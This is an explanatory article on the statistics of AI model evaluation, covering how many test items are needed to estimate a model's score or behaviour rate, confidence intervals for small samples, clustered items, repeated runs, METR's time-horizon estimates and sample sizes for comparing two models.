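# Estimating how an AI model behaves from a small set of evaluation items: sample size and validation

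## What is estimated, and from what data

Evaluators measure an AI model by running it on a set of questions, prompts or tasks, often thousands of them, and averaging the results. Efficient benchmarking, or benchmark prediction, means estimating the result on the full set from a small part of it, sometimes using results from models that have already completed the whole set. A closely related problem in tests of conduct is estimating how often a model refuses, deceives or gives dangerous advice.

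An evaluator has the budget to ask a new model 100 of the 10,000 questions in a test, and the model gets 60 right. The natural estimate for the whole test is 60%. That may well be good enough, depending on how the evaluator picked the 100 questions, whether the 10,000 questions matter in themselves or only as examples of a broader set, and what other models' results can add. The table shows a smaller case that is easier to work through, with ten questions instead of 10,000. In it, 1 marks a correct answer, 0 a wrong one, and a question mark a question the evaluator has not asked the new model.

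| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| New model | ? | 1 | ? | ? | 1 | ? | 0 | ? | 1 | ? | ? |

Each numbered column gives the models' scores on one item, which is a test question, prompt or task. The score is usually 0 or 1, and in a test of conduct a 1 can mean that the model showed the behaviour. A model's full score is its average over all N = 10 items. Models A to D are the M = 4 reference models, which have run on every item. The new model is the target model, and it has run on k = 4 items. Its mean on those four items, 75%, is called the plain average and does not use the reference models' scores. Suppose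 the target would also get items 1, 4 and 8 right and items 3, 6 and 10 wrong, which the evaluator cannot yet know. Its full score would then be 60%.

Papers describe this same table in different terms. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, write "source models" for reference models and "random sampling" for the plain average on randomly picked items. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, write "queries" for items and "sample score" for the plain average. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) applies the layout to agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, and includes the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses whole benchmarks as columns and fills in a model's missing scores from its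 results on up to ten other benchmarks.

### The full score and the behaviour rate

The target's 75% can be an estimate of either the full score on these ten items or the behaviour rate, which is the share of all items of this kind, including unwritten ones, on which the model would succeed or show the behaviour. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards institute NIST, make the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works with the behaviour rate throughout, treating the questions in a test as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen population.

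If the evaluator runs the target on all ten items, the full score is then known to be 60%, but the behaviour rate is still an estimate, now from ten items instead of four. The difference between the two also matters for test sets of realistic size. HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, has 164 items. A model that solves 139 of them has a full score of 84.8%, but by Miller's formulas (below) its success rate on problems like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 90%. With 10,000 items and a score of 60%, the margin shrinks to about one percentage point either way.

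NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, describes an evaluation of 22 models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they also include error from the choice of questions. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the fixed benchmark even when there is not enough evidence to conclude that they differ on similar questions.

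A small set of items can be used to estimate a model's full benchmark score, as for a leaderboard, or its behaviour rate, such as how often it helps with dangerous requests in general. Most of the benchmark-prediction literature estimates the full score, so a two-point error there is a difference of two points from the average over all N benchmark items. An evaluator who wants the behaviour rate also has to add the uncertainty from having only N items, which is nearly seven points either way for 200 items and a rate of 60%. This figure assumes the items resemble random draws from the requests of interest. If one team wrote every prompt in one style, no formula accounts for the difference between that style and what users type.

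Many models answer with some randomness, so the same model can get an item right today and wrong tomorrow. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such statistics, points out that a model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Miller handles this by splitting each item's score into the model's average score on that item and a random part. One pass over all N items therefore measures the full score with some random error, which repeated passes reduce.

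### Bias, variance and the width of an interval

There are 210 ways to pick four items out of ten. Across these samples, the target's plain average ranges from 0% (items 3, 6, 7 and 10) to 100%, with 50% and 75% the most common results. Bias is the gap between an estimator's average over repeated draws and the true value. The 210 estimates average exactly 60%, which is the target's full score, so the bias is zero. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and the standard error is its square root. In the small table the standard error is 20 percentage points, so an estimate of 75% is not unusual for this model.

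A real evaluator has one draw, not 210, and must estimate the standard error from it. For items with scores of 0 or 1, Miller gives the formula

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\bar{s}\,(1-\bar{s})/k},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the plain average. For 60 right answers out of 100 this gives 4.9 points. A 95% confidence interval is a range built so that, over many repetitions of the whole procedure, about 95 in 100 such ranges contain the true value. Miller's version is the plain average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here means 50.4% to 69.6%. That may look alarmingly wide, but typical errors are smaller than the ends of the interval. Zhang and colleagues found that the plain average on 100 random items missed the full score by 3.3 points on average across 19 benchmarks.

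Repeating an evaluation doesn't remove bias. Suppose the evaluator runs the four items that the most reference models solve, which are items 1, 2, 4 and 8. The target gets all of them right, so the estimate is 100%, and running the same four again changes nothing. The evaluator could instead ignore the target and guess the mean full score of the reference models, 50%, which is a milder and more useful kind of bias. That guess is ten points too low for this target, but it has no variance from sampling items because it doesn't depend on which items the evaluator draws.

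Helm and colleagues tested both estimators on MedQA, a set of 1,000 medical exam questions. The mean of the reference models, which treats the target as an average model, differed from other models' full scores by 13.1 points on average, regardless of the number of items. The plain average of the target's own answers was off by 42.9 points with one item, 17.7 with four, 8.7 with 16 and 4.3 with 64. The plain average therefore became more accurate than the reference mean somewhere between four and 16 items.

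Most estimators that use other models' results try to combine low bias with low variance. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024), the source of the claim that 100 curated items can stand in for a 14,000-item test, describes the tradeoff. The mean on random items has low bias but may have high variance when k is small. An estimate from a statistical model fitted on earlier results has low variance, but if that model fits the data badly, the estimate's bias can be large and does not vanish as k grows. The paper's preferred estimator is a weighted mix of the mean on the chosen items and a model-based estimate, with more weight on the observed answers as k rises.

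### Items and models as separate sample sizes

Papers in this area report two sample sizes that are easy to confuse. One is k, the number of items used to measure the target, and the other is M, the number of reference models used to find a rule that turns the k item scores into an estimate of the full score. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) treats finding this rule as an ordinary regression, where each reference model is one data point, each chosen item is one feature (an input to the rule), and the full score is the quantity to predict.

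A table of 20 models by 10,000 items contains 200,000 zeros and ones but gives the regression only 20 data points, one per model. Adding items widens the choice of items without adding data points. Real data can be about this lopsided. The version of HELM Lite that Maia Polo and colleagues used had about 10,000 items and 30 models, whereas their data from the Open LLM Leaderboard covered about 29,000 items and 395 models. The number of rows can also overstate M. For their coding benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues ran ten models at three temperatures each (temperature sets how random a model's answers are), which left 24 or 25 usable rows per benchmark. One model in three settings is surely less informative than three unrelated models, and the paper's experiments never put the same model in both the fitting and testing sets of a split.

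The small table shows the problem with a low M. A weighted sum of the four items that the target has run, plus a constant, has five free numbers, but there are only four full scores to fit. A rule that gives 20% plus 20 points for each correct answer on items 2, 5 and 9 reproduces the scores of A, B, C and D exactly. Replacing item 5 with item 7 fits them equally well, because the two items have identical columns in the upper four rows. The first rule gives the target 80% and the second gives it 60%, and we can't choose between them from those rows.

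Overfitting means fitting chance features of the data at hand, which leads to larger errors on new data. Such coincidences become more common as the number of items grows. Four models can produce only 16 different columns of zeros and ones, so among 10,000 items each pattern would appear 625 times on average.

Experiments that vary M support the same conclusion. *Learning More from Less* (2026) compares methods with 5, 10, 15 and 20 reference models and reports that those using only the models' outputs perform much worse with five. In tests by Bowyer and colleagues on items scored 0 or 1, the method they recommend performed poorly with very few reference models but outperformed the others with 30 and 50. This is some evidence that dozens of reference models are better than a handful, though the number needed surely depends on how varied they are.

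Augmented inverse propensity weighting, a method that Zhang and colleagues adapt from statistics, treats items rather than models as the data points. For each target, it fits a separate regression over the k items, using the M reference models' scores on each item as the features. Additional items help the fit because they add data points.

The data from the reference models normally has to be complete. According to *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026), all earlier methods that run a subset of items need item-level results or responses from every reference model on a common set of items. Public leaderboards don't always provide these, and Helm and colleagues had to limit each analysis to models evaluated on the same items.

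A perfect fit to the reference models proves little, so a rule has to be tested on models that were not used to fit it. If we leave model A out of the table and fit a rule on B, C and D, there is no reason to give item 9 any weight, because all three models score 0 on it. The rule "20% plus 20 points each for items 2 and 5" fits all three exactly, but it predicts 60% for A, which is 20 points below A's full score of 80%.

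Held-out validation keeps some reference models out of the fitting and measures the error only on those models. Maia Polo and colleagues held out a quarter of their 395 leaderboard models. Leaving out each model in turn gives the leave-one-out error, which has its own problems on small sets. With any split, the held-out models must also play no part in choosing the items, or they no longer count as unseen.

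### Why the sets are small, and the order of decisions

Evaluators usually estimate from a small set of items because running a full benchmark takes too much computing time or money. Zhang and colleagues cite 4,200 GPU hours for running a single large model on HELM, a suite of many tests, and Maia Polo and colleagues put the price through a commercial interface at over $10,000. Developers who want to follow a model during training have to repeat the evaluation at every checkpoint. Long tasks add to the computing time, since one item may involve executing code, a conversation of many turns, or many answers to the same question. Bowyer and colleagues used 128 answers per item in their coding experiments.

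Other sets are small because nobody has a larger one. Where specialists must write and check each item, N may be only a few hundred. Rare behaviours are even harder to measure. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000, a run of 100 random prompts has about a 90% chance of showing no misbehaviour. In these cases there is often no large table to reconstruct and there may be no reference models, so the behaviour rate is the only sensible target and most cross-model methods cannot be used.

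For the evaluator with 100 items to spend, the decisions come in this order:

1. Decide whether the full score or the behaviour rate is the quantity of interest.
2. Set k from the size of error that the decision at hand can tolerate, before looking at any results.
3. Choose the items, either at random or by using the reference models' results.
4. Choose the estimator. The plain average needs no reference models; a linear or flexible rule needs enough of them for its number of features.
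5. Check the whole procedure, item choice included, on models that had no part in it. These should differ from the reference models about as much as the target does.
6. Report the estimate with its interval, along with k, N and M.

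## How many items one model's score needs

After choosing between the full score and the behaviour rate, an evaluator decides how many items to run. For a plain average over randomly drawn items, this calculation starts with the variance of a single item's score.

Suppose the target model gets a randomly drawn item right with probability p. Its score is then 1 with probability p, which lies 1 − p above the mean, and 0 with probability 1 − p, which lies p below it. The average squared distance from the mean is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of k scores has variance kp(1 − p). Dividing that sum by k to get the average divides the variance by k², and the square root of the result is the standard error:

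$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{p(1-p)/k}.$$

The table gives, in percentage points, the half-width of a 95% interval, which is 1.96 standard errors. The last column applies to the full score on a set of 1,000 items.

| Items run (k) | p = 50% | p = 10% or 90% | p = 50%, full score, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 | 8.3 | 13.5 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 9.3 |
| 400 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0 |

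Because k is under a square root, halving the width requires four times as many items. For a desired half-width h, k = p(1 − p)(1.96/h)². If p is 50%, a half-width of five points requires 385 items, and two points requires 2,401. Since p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, that is the safe value to plan with before any results are in. If earlier models of the same kind scored around 90%, a half-width of two points would need about 865 items.

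### When the set of items is finite

The last column is narrower because an evaluator who draws without repeats from a fixed set uses the set up. The correction multiplies the standard error by

$$\sqrt{(N-k)/(N-1)}.$$

In the ten-item table, the target's full score was 60% and the evaluator ran four items. The uncorrected formula gives a standard error of 24.5 points. Multiplying by the correction, the square root of 6/9 (0.816), reduces it to 20 points, which is exactly the standard deviation of the scores from the 210 possible samples. For most benchmarks the effect is much smaller. Running a tenth of the items narrows the interval by about 5%, and running 100 out of 10,000 narrows it by half a percent. The precision of a small sample therefore depends almost entirely on the number of items run (k) and hardly at all on the number in the benchmark (N).

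The correction is valid only when the target is the full score. If the target is the behaviour rate, even a complete run is a sample, so the interval must not shrink to zero at k = N. The correction also removes only the error from drawing items. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) uses a variance formula from survey sampling that does not apply the correction to the noise from a model's random answers.

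### Small samples and scores near the limits

The figure of 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of independent draws follows a bell curve more closely as the number of draws grows. With few items, the match is poor. The usual formula also substitutes the observed average for the unknown p, which can make the interval badly wrong. If a model gets 20 out of 20 items right, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%.

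In *Position*, a separate paper from the 2026 one on regression, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how much this matters using artificial data, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 sets of test results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). For every set, they built intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%. They then measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true rate. For a 95% interval, coverage should be 95%.

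The normal intervals fell well short of their nominal coverage, as did intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores many times and uses the spread of the resampled averages. Calculated directly for the same design, the average coverage of the 95% normal interval is about 50% with 3 items, 77% with 10, 87% with 30 and 92% with 100. Much of the shortfall comes from samples in which the model gets every item right or every item wrong, because the interval then has zero width. With ten items and a uniformly drawn success rate, this happens in two of eleven equally likely outcomes. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the normal and bootstrap intervals were wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved.

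They recommend either of two replacements:

- The Wilson interval contains every value of p for which the observed average lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from that p instead of from the observed average.
- The Beta-Binomial interval is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a prior, a distribution of belief about p before the test. With a uniform prior and s successes in k items, the updated belief is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + k − s, and the interval is its middle 95%.

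A third option, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, excludes a value of p only if that value would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, less than 2.5% of the time. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. Here are all four intervals for a 20-item test.

| Method | 19 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
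| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Exact | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Beta-Binomial, uniform prior | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The normal interval's lower end is a less obvious but more serious problem than its impossible upper end of 104.6%. It excludes a true rate of 80%, which the other three intervals include. A model with that rate would get at least 19 of 20 items right about 7% of the time.

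The simulation favored the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guaranteed that its average coverage would be correct. Further tests in the paper partly address this objection. They used models that do better or worse than the prior assumes, and Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal intervals. The Wilson interval, which uses no prior, also did well, so the case against the normal interval doesn't depend on accepting Bayesian statistics.

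*Position* acknowledges that the normal interval works with thousands of items but deliberately gives no cutoff. For 60 right out of 100, the Wilson interval is 50.2% to 69.1%, within about half a point of the normal interval at each end. For scores near 0% or 100%, it takes many more items before the two intervals agree. Wilson takes one line of code, so there's little reason not to use it every time.

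### Behaviours that never appear in the sample

Tests of conduct often end at the very edge, with no failures at all. If the behaviour rate is p, the chance that k independent items all come out clean is (1 − p)^k. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the p at which this chance equals 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

For 100 clean items, the bound is 2.95%. For k clean items, 3/k is a good approximation. A bound of 1% requires 299 clean items, and a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995. With one failure, a bound of 1% requires 473 items instead of 299. The Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives nearly the same bound, 2.92% for 100 clean items.

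These bounds can be too loose to be reassuring. A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 failures in a million requests, and an evaluation with fewer than 299 items could not rule it out.

Like any interval for a behaviour rate, they also assume independent random draws from the requests the claim is about. If a safety team wrote unusually hard prompts instead, the failure rate in ordinary use may be far below 3%, or above 3% if the team missed a whole type of request. A bound based on random draws from ordinary traffic doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for prompts that cause failures. If the grader notices only 80% of failures, 100 items with no detected failures support a bound of 3.7%, not 3%.

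### Items that share a source

Items in capability tests are often not independent either, because they come in groups. A reading test has several questions about each passage, and a translated test has the same question in several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage will tend to get all the questions about it wrong, so five questions about one passage provide less information than one question about each of five passages.

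Miller brought a standard remedy from the social sciences to language-model evaluation, the clustered standard error:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{k}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

To get $D_c$, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from each score in group c and adds up the differences. When a model tends to get a group's items right or wrong together, the differences mostly have the same sign and add up to a large total, which increases the standard error. If scores within groups are unrelated, the differences partly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

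In Miller's calculations for Anthropic models, the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage.

For planning, survey statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. Dividing the total number of items, k, by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

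Qiu tested how well this works in advance on one small model, using GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of grade-school maths problems from templates. When the 100 problems each came from a different template, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws. When they were ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. The ordinary interval stayed about as wide, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

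With ρ at 0.74, the design effect for ten variants is 7.7, so those 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The simple formula predicts a 2.8-fold increase in the standard deviation, but the measured increase was 3.5-fold. The formula omits the finite-set correction, which matters here because the sample with 100 templates included much of the available pool, so its scores varied less than the formula assumes. With the correction, Qiu predicted a 3.49-fold increase, close to the measured 3.52.

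Sharing a source doesn't always reduce the effective sample size this much. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories, ρ was only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories were equivalent to about 26 random ones.

A clustered formula is unreliable when a test has very few groups, because it has to estimate the variation between groups from those few. Qiu resampled whole groups, which relies on the same information, and got 85% coverage with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and 0% with one. Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with two to 60 groups of five questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every size, though they again generated the data from the model they fitted.

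Qiu estimates ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results, and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for the average score. If the evaluator can still choose the items, a simpler option is to take them from as many sources as possible.

### Several runs of the same item

Ten answers to one question are an extreme case of items that share a source. Miller's split of each score into the item's own average and a random part shows what repeats can and cannot do. If V_b is the variance between items' average scores, V_w the average variance between runs of one item, and r the number of runs per item, then

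$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{k}\left(V_b + \frac{V_w}{r}\right).$$

Running each item more times shrinks only the second term. Miller gives an example where the model's chance of success varies uniformly across items between 0 and 1, so V_b is 1/12 and V_w is 1/6. With 30 items, the standard errors for the behaviour rate are as follows.

| Design | Answers collected | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
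| 30 items, 1 run each | 30 | 9.1 |
| 30 items, 10 runs each | 300 | 5.8 |
| 30 items, unlimited runs | no limit | 5.3 |
| 300 items, 1 run each | 300 | 2.9 |

An evaluator who pools the 300 answers from 30 items and puts k = 300 into the simple formula reports a standard error of 2.9 points when the true figure is 5.8, so the interval is half as wide as it should be. The 300 answers give as much precision as 75 items run once, and even unlimited runs of the same 30 items would match only 90. The correct method is to average the ten runs of each item, then compute the standard error across the 30 averages.

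Real models' results vary both between tasks and between repeated runs of the same task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Repeated runs add information only about the inconsistent group.

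If the 30 items are the whole benchmark and the goal is to estimate the full score, however, repeats are the only way to gain precision. The variance between items no longer counts because there are no other items to sample, and running each item ten times reduces the standard error to 2.4 points. Lowering the model's temperature makes its answers more consistent, but it is no substitute for repeats. Miller shows that it can move the randomness into the differences between items, where repeats don't help, or change the average score.

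Hierarchical Bayesian models account for items, groups and runs together. They give each item its own success rate and treat those rates as draws from a common distribution, which they estimate from the same data. Results from other items therefore strongly affect the estimate for an item with two runs, but barely affect the estimate for an item with 50. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies this method to benchmarks made of several tasks, where it makes estimates for tasks with few questions more stable. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach to areas of use, combining the reliability of each subdomain into a weighted total.

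*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how language models carry grammatical rules from one language to another, uses a typical specification. It tests 72 separately trained models on the same items and treats the log-odds of a correct answer as the sum of an average for the experimental condition, an adjustment for the item and an adjustment for the trained model. The adjustments account for some items being harder than others and some models being better or worse overall.

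Some Bayesian methods for repeated runs estimate uncertainty only for the prompts in the test. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) derives the mean and variance of a model's average success over those prompts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives each prompt a separate Beta prior and uses the results so far to choose which prompt to run again. This took fewer samples than running all prompts equally often. The intervals from both methods suit the full score, but they are too narrow for a behaviour rate because they leave out V_b.

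### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurements have all of these problems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its original paper, defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite were at least 16 hours long. With five items, the normal formula gives a success rate a margin of error of about plus or minus 44 percentage points. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

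The horizon is a point on a fitted curve, so tasks of all lengths contribute to it. As METR (2026) explains in a note of 20 March on its modelling assumptions, the chance of success on a task that takes people time t is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}},$$

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits both numbers separately for each model. Its roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and each task in a large family gets less weight. For the interval, METR resamples families, then tasks within them, then attempts. Several runs of one task therefore don't pass for several tasks.

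Near the end of the suite, the estimated horizon depends heavily on β. If a model succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks and there are few longer tasks to go by, its curve reaches 50% at 9.3 hours when β is 1 and at 16.4 hours when β is 0.6. Much of the evidence on β comes from short tasks. On one-minute tasks, the steeper curve (β = 1) predicts a 0.2% failure rate and the shallower one 1.6%. A few careless failures on trivial tasks can therefore add hours to the estimated horizon by making the fitted curve shallower. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, which lowered the estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9 even though it improved the model's record.

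METR's correction of 3 March 2026 also concerned the slope. Until then, the fitting procedure had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised their 80% horizons. The note of 20 March explains this mistake and reports results for other reasonable curves, which lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. In tests on task families left out of the fit, a single slope shared by all models predicted best, so estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

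Most of these alternatives stay inside the published intervals, but the intervals are so wide that this is weak evidence that the choices are safe. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often shifting estimates by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few optimization tasks on which the model did very well.

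More long tasks help narrow the interval. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the others.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts as well raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double across successive models, changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much better established than any one model's horizon.

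Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about rapid AI progress, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low threshold and that the same suite still has plenty of headroom at 80% or 95%. He is right that an 80% horizon falls at shorter tasks, of which METR has more. But the 80% horizon also changes most with the choice of curve, so raising the threshold replaces one source of error with another.

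Task difficulty may not rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The refitted curves also predicted held-out results better.

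METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The longer tasks add items where the old suite had almost none, but graders disagree about work that people must judge, and the interval has to cover that extra variance.

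## How many items it takes to tell two models apart

Evaluators often care more about whether one model beats another than about either model's score. If the two models run on separate random samples, one may draw easier items. The variances of the two scores add, so Miller gives the standard error of the difference as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). With 100 items each and scores near 60%, that is 6.9 points. The observed gap must therefore reach 13.6 points to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that two equally good models would show a gap at least that large only one time in 20.

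If both models run on the same items, an unusually easy sample raises both scores, and its effect largely cancels out of the difference. In the ten-item table, models A and B score 80% and 60%, and their results differ only on items 3 and 9, which A solves and B does not. Models B and C are also 20 points apart, but their results differ on four items, with B alone solving items 4, 5 and 7 and C alone solving item 10. The item-by-item difference has a variance of 0.16 for A and B and 0.36 for B and C. If each model ran on a separate sample, the variances would be 0.40 and 0.48. Using the same items therefore reduces the variance in both cases, but much more for A and B, whose results rarely differ.

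McNemar's test is the standard significance test for comparing two models marked right or wrong on the same items. Card, Henderson and colleagues explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) that it uses only the items on which the models disagree. If b of these items favour one model and c favour the other, the gap is significant at the 5% level when (b − c)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84. Suppose one model gets six more items right than the other out of 100. If the disagreements split 12 to 6, the statistic is 2 and the gap could easily be chance. If they split 6 to 0, the statistic is 6 and the gap is significant.

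With so few disagreements, the version of the test also matters. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the mid-p version, which counts half the probability of the observed result, needs at most about three more pairs than the simple formula gives, while the exact conditional test needs considerably more.

Checking whether two models' separate intervals overlap is a weaker way to tell them apart than resampling the cases for both models together. *JevBench* (2026), a test of models that make probabilistic decisions, compared 21 models on the same cases. The overlap check separated 153 of the 210 pairs, while joint resampling separated 172.

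### The formula for a given gap

Let g be the true gap in accuracy between two models, and q the share of items that exactly one of them gets right. Only the better model is right on (q + g)/2 of the items, and only the weaker model is right on (q − g)/2. The difference in their scores on an item is +1, −1 or 0, with mean g. The mean of its square is q, so its variance is q − g², and the standard error of the gap over k items is the square root of (q − g²)/k.

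An observed gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Evaluators usually also want 80% power, an 80% chance of getting a significant result when the gap is real. For that, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. Squaring 2.80 gives 7.85 and the required number of items:

$$k \approx \frac{7.85\,(q-g^2)}{g^2}.$$

For a gap of three points (g = 0.03), this comes to roughly 1,700 items if the models differ on 20% of them and 860 if they differ on 10%. If the models were tested on separate samples and scored near 60%, each would need about 4,200 items.

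A comparison can still detect a true gap smaller than the one it was designed to detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) warns against treating the detectable gap as a significance threshold. With 1,700 items and q at 0.2, an observed gap of 2.1 points is already significant, and a true gap of that size would reach significance about half the time.

Card and colleagues simulate a two-point gap between models that differ on 10% of the items. Power is about 25% with 500 items and nearly 80% with 2,000, which matches the formula's 1,950. The 500-item test misses most real gaps of this size and exaggerates the ones it detects. Only unusually large observed gaps reach significance, so the significant ones average almost four points, nearly twice the true gap. Some significant results from such weak tests even favor the worse model.

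The hardest input to guess is q, and the best source for it is earlier results from similar models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the two models. This is about half the variance of an unpaired comparison. The rule implies a q of about 0.24 for models near 60% accuracy and 0.09 for models near 90%, so detecting a three-point gap would take about 2,100 items in the first case and 790 in the second. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, so the rule may not hold for tests of conduct.

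Similar systems can differ on far fewer items. In the video study, systems with and without extra evidence in the input differed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of the items. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a 322-item test in twelve languages and mixed-language text, the top five systems differed on 3.6%. Even so, at the stricter 1% significance level the test could reliably detect only gaps of 3.6 points or more, and the largest gap among those five was 2.8. Each language had only about 26 items, and if two systems differed on a quarter of them, the gap would have to be 34 points to be reliably detected.

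Items that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, don't help separate any two models. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports 148 such items out of 406 for the twelve models tested.

Many public rankings do not meet the standard of 80% power. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 items. Four of the nine gaps between neighbours were too small to detect with 80% power at that sample size. The count rose to six after allowing for the grouping of items by subject. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense with 10,042 items, a gap of 0.46 points between two models was significant by the simple McNemar formula (p = 0.049) but not by the exact test (p = 0.054).

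Kotawala also describes a shortcut that gives about half the correct number of items. It multiplies one model's variance by one minus the correlation between the models' scores, but the variance of the difference between the scores depends on both models' variances. For models at 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 items instead of 1,028.

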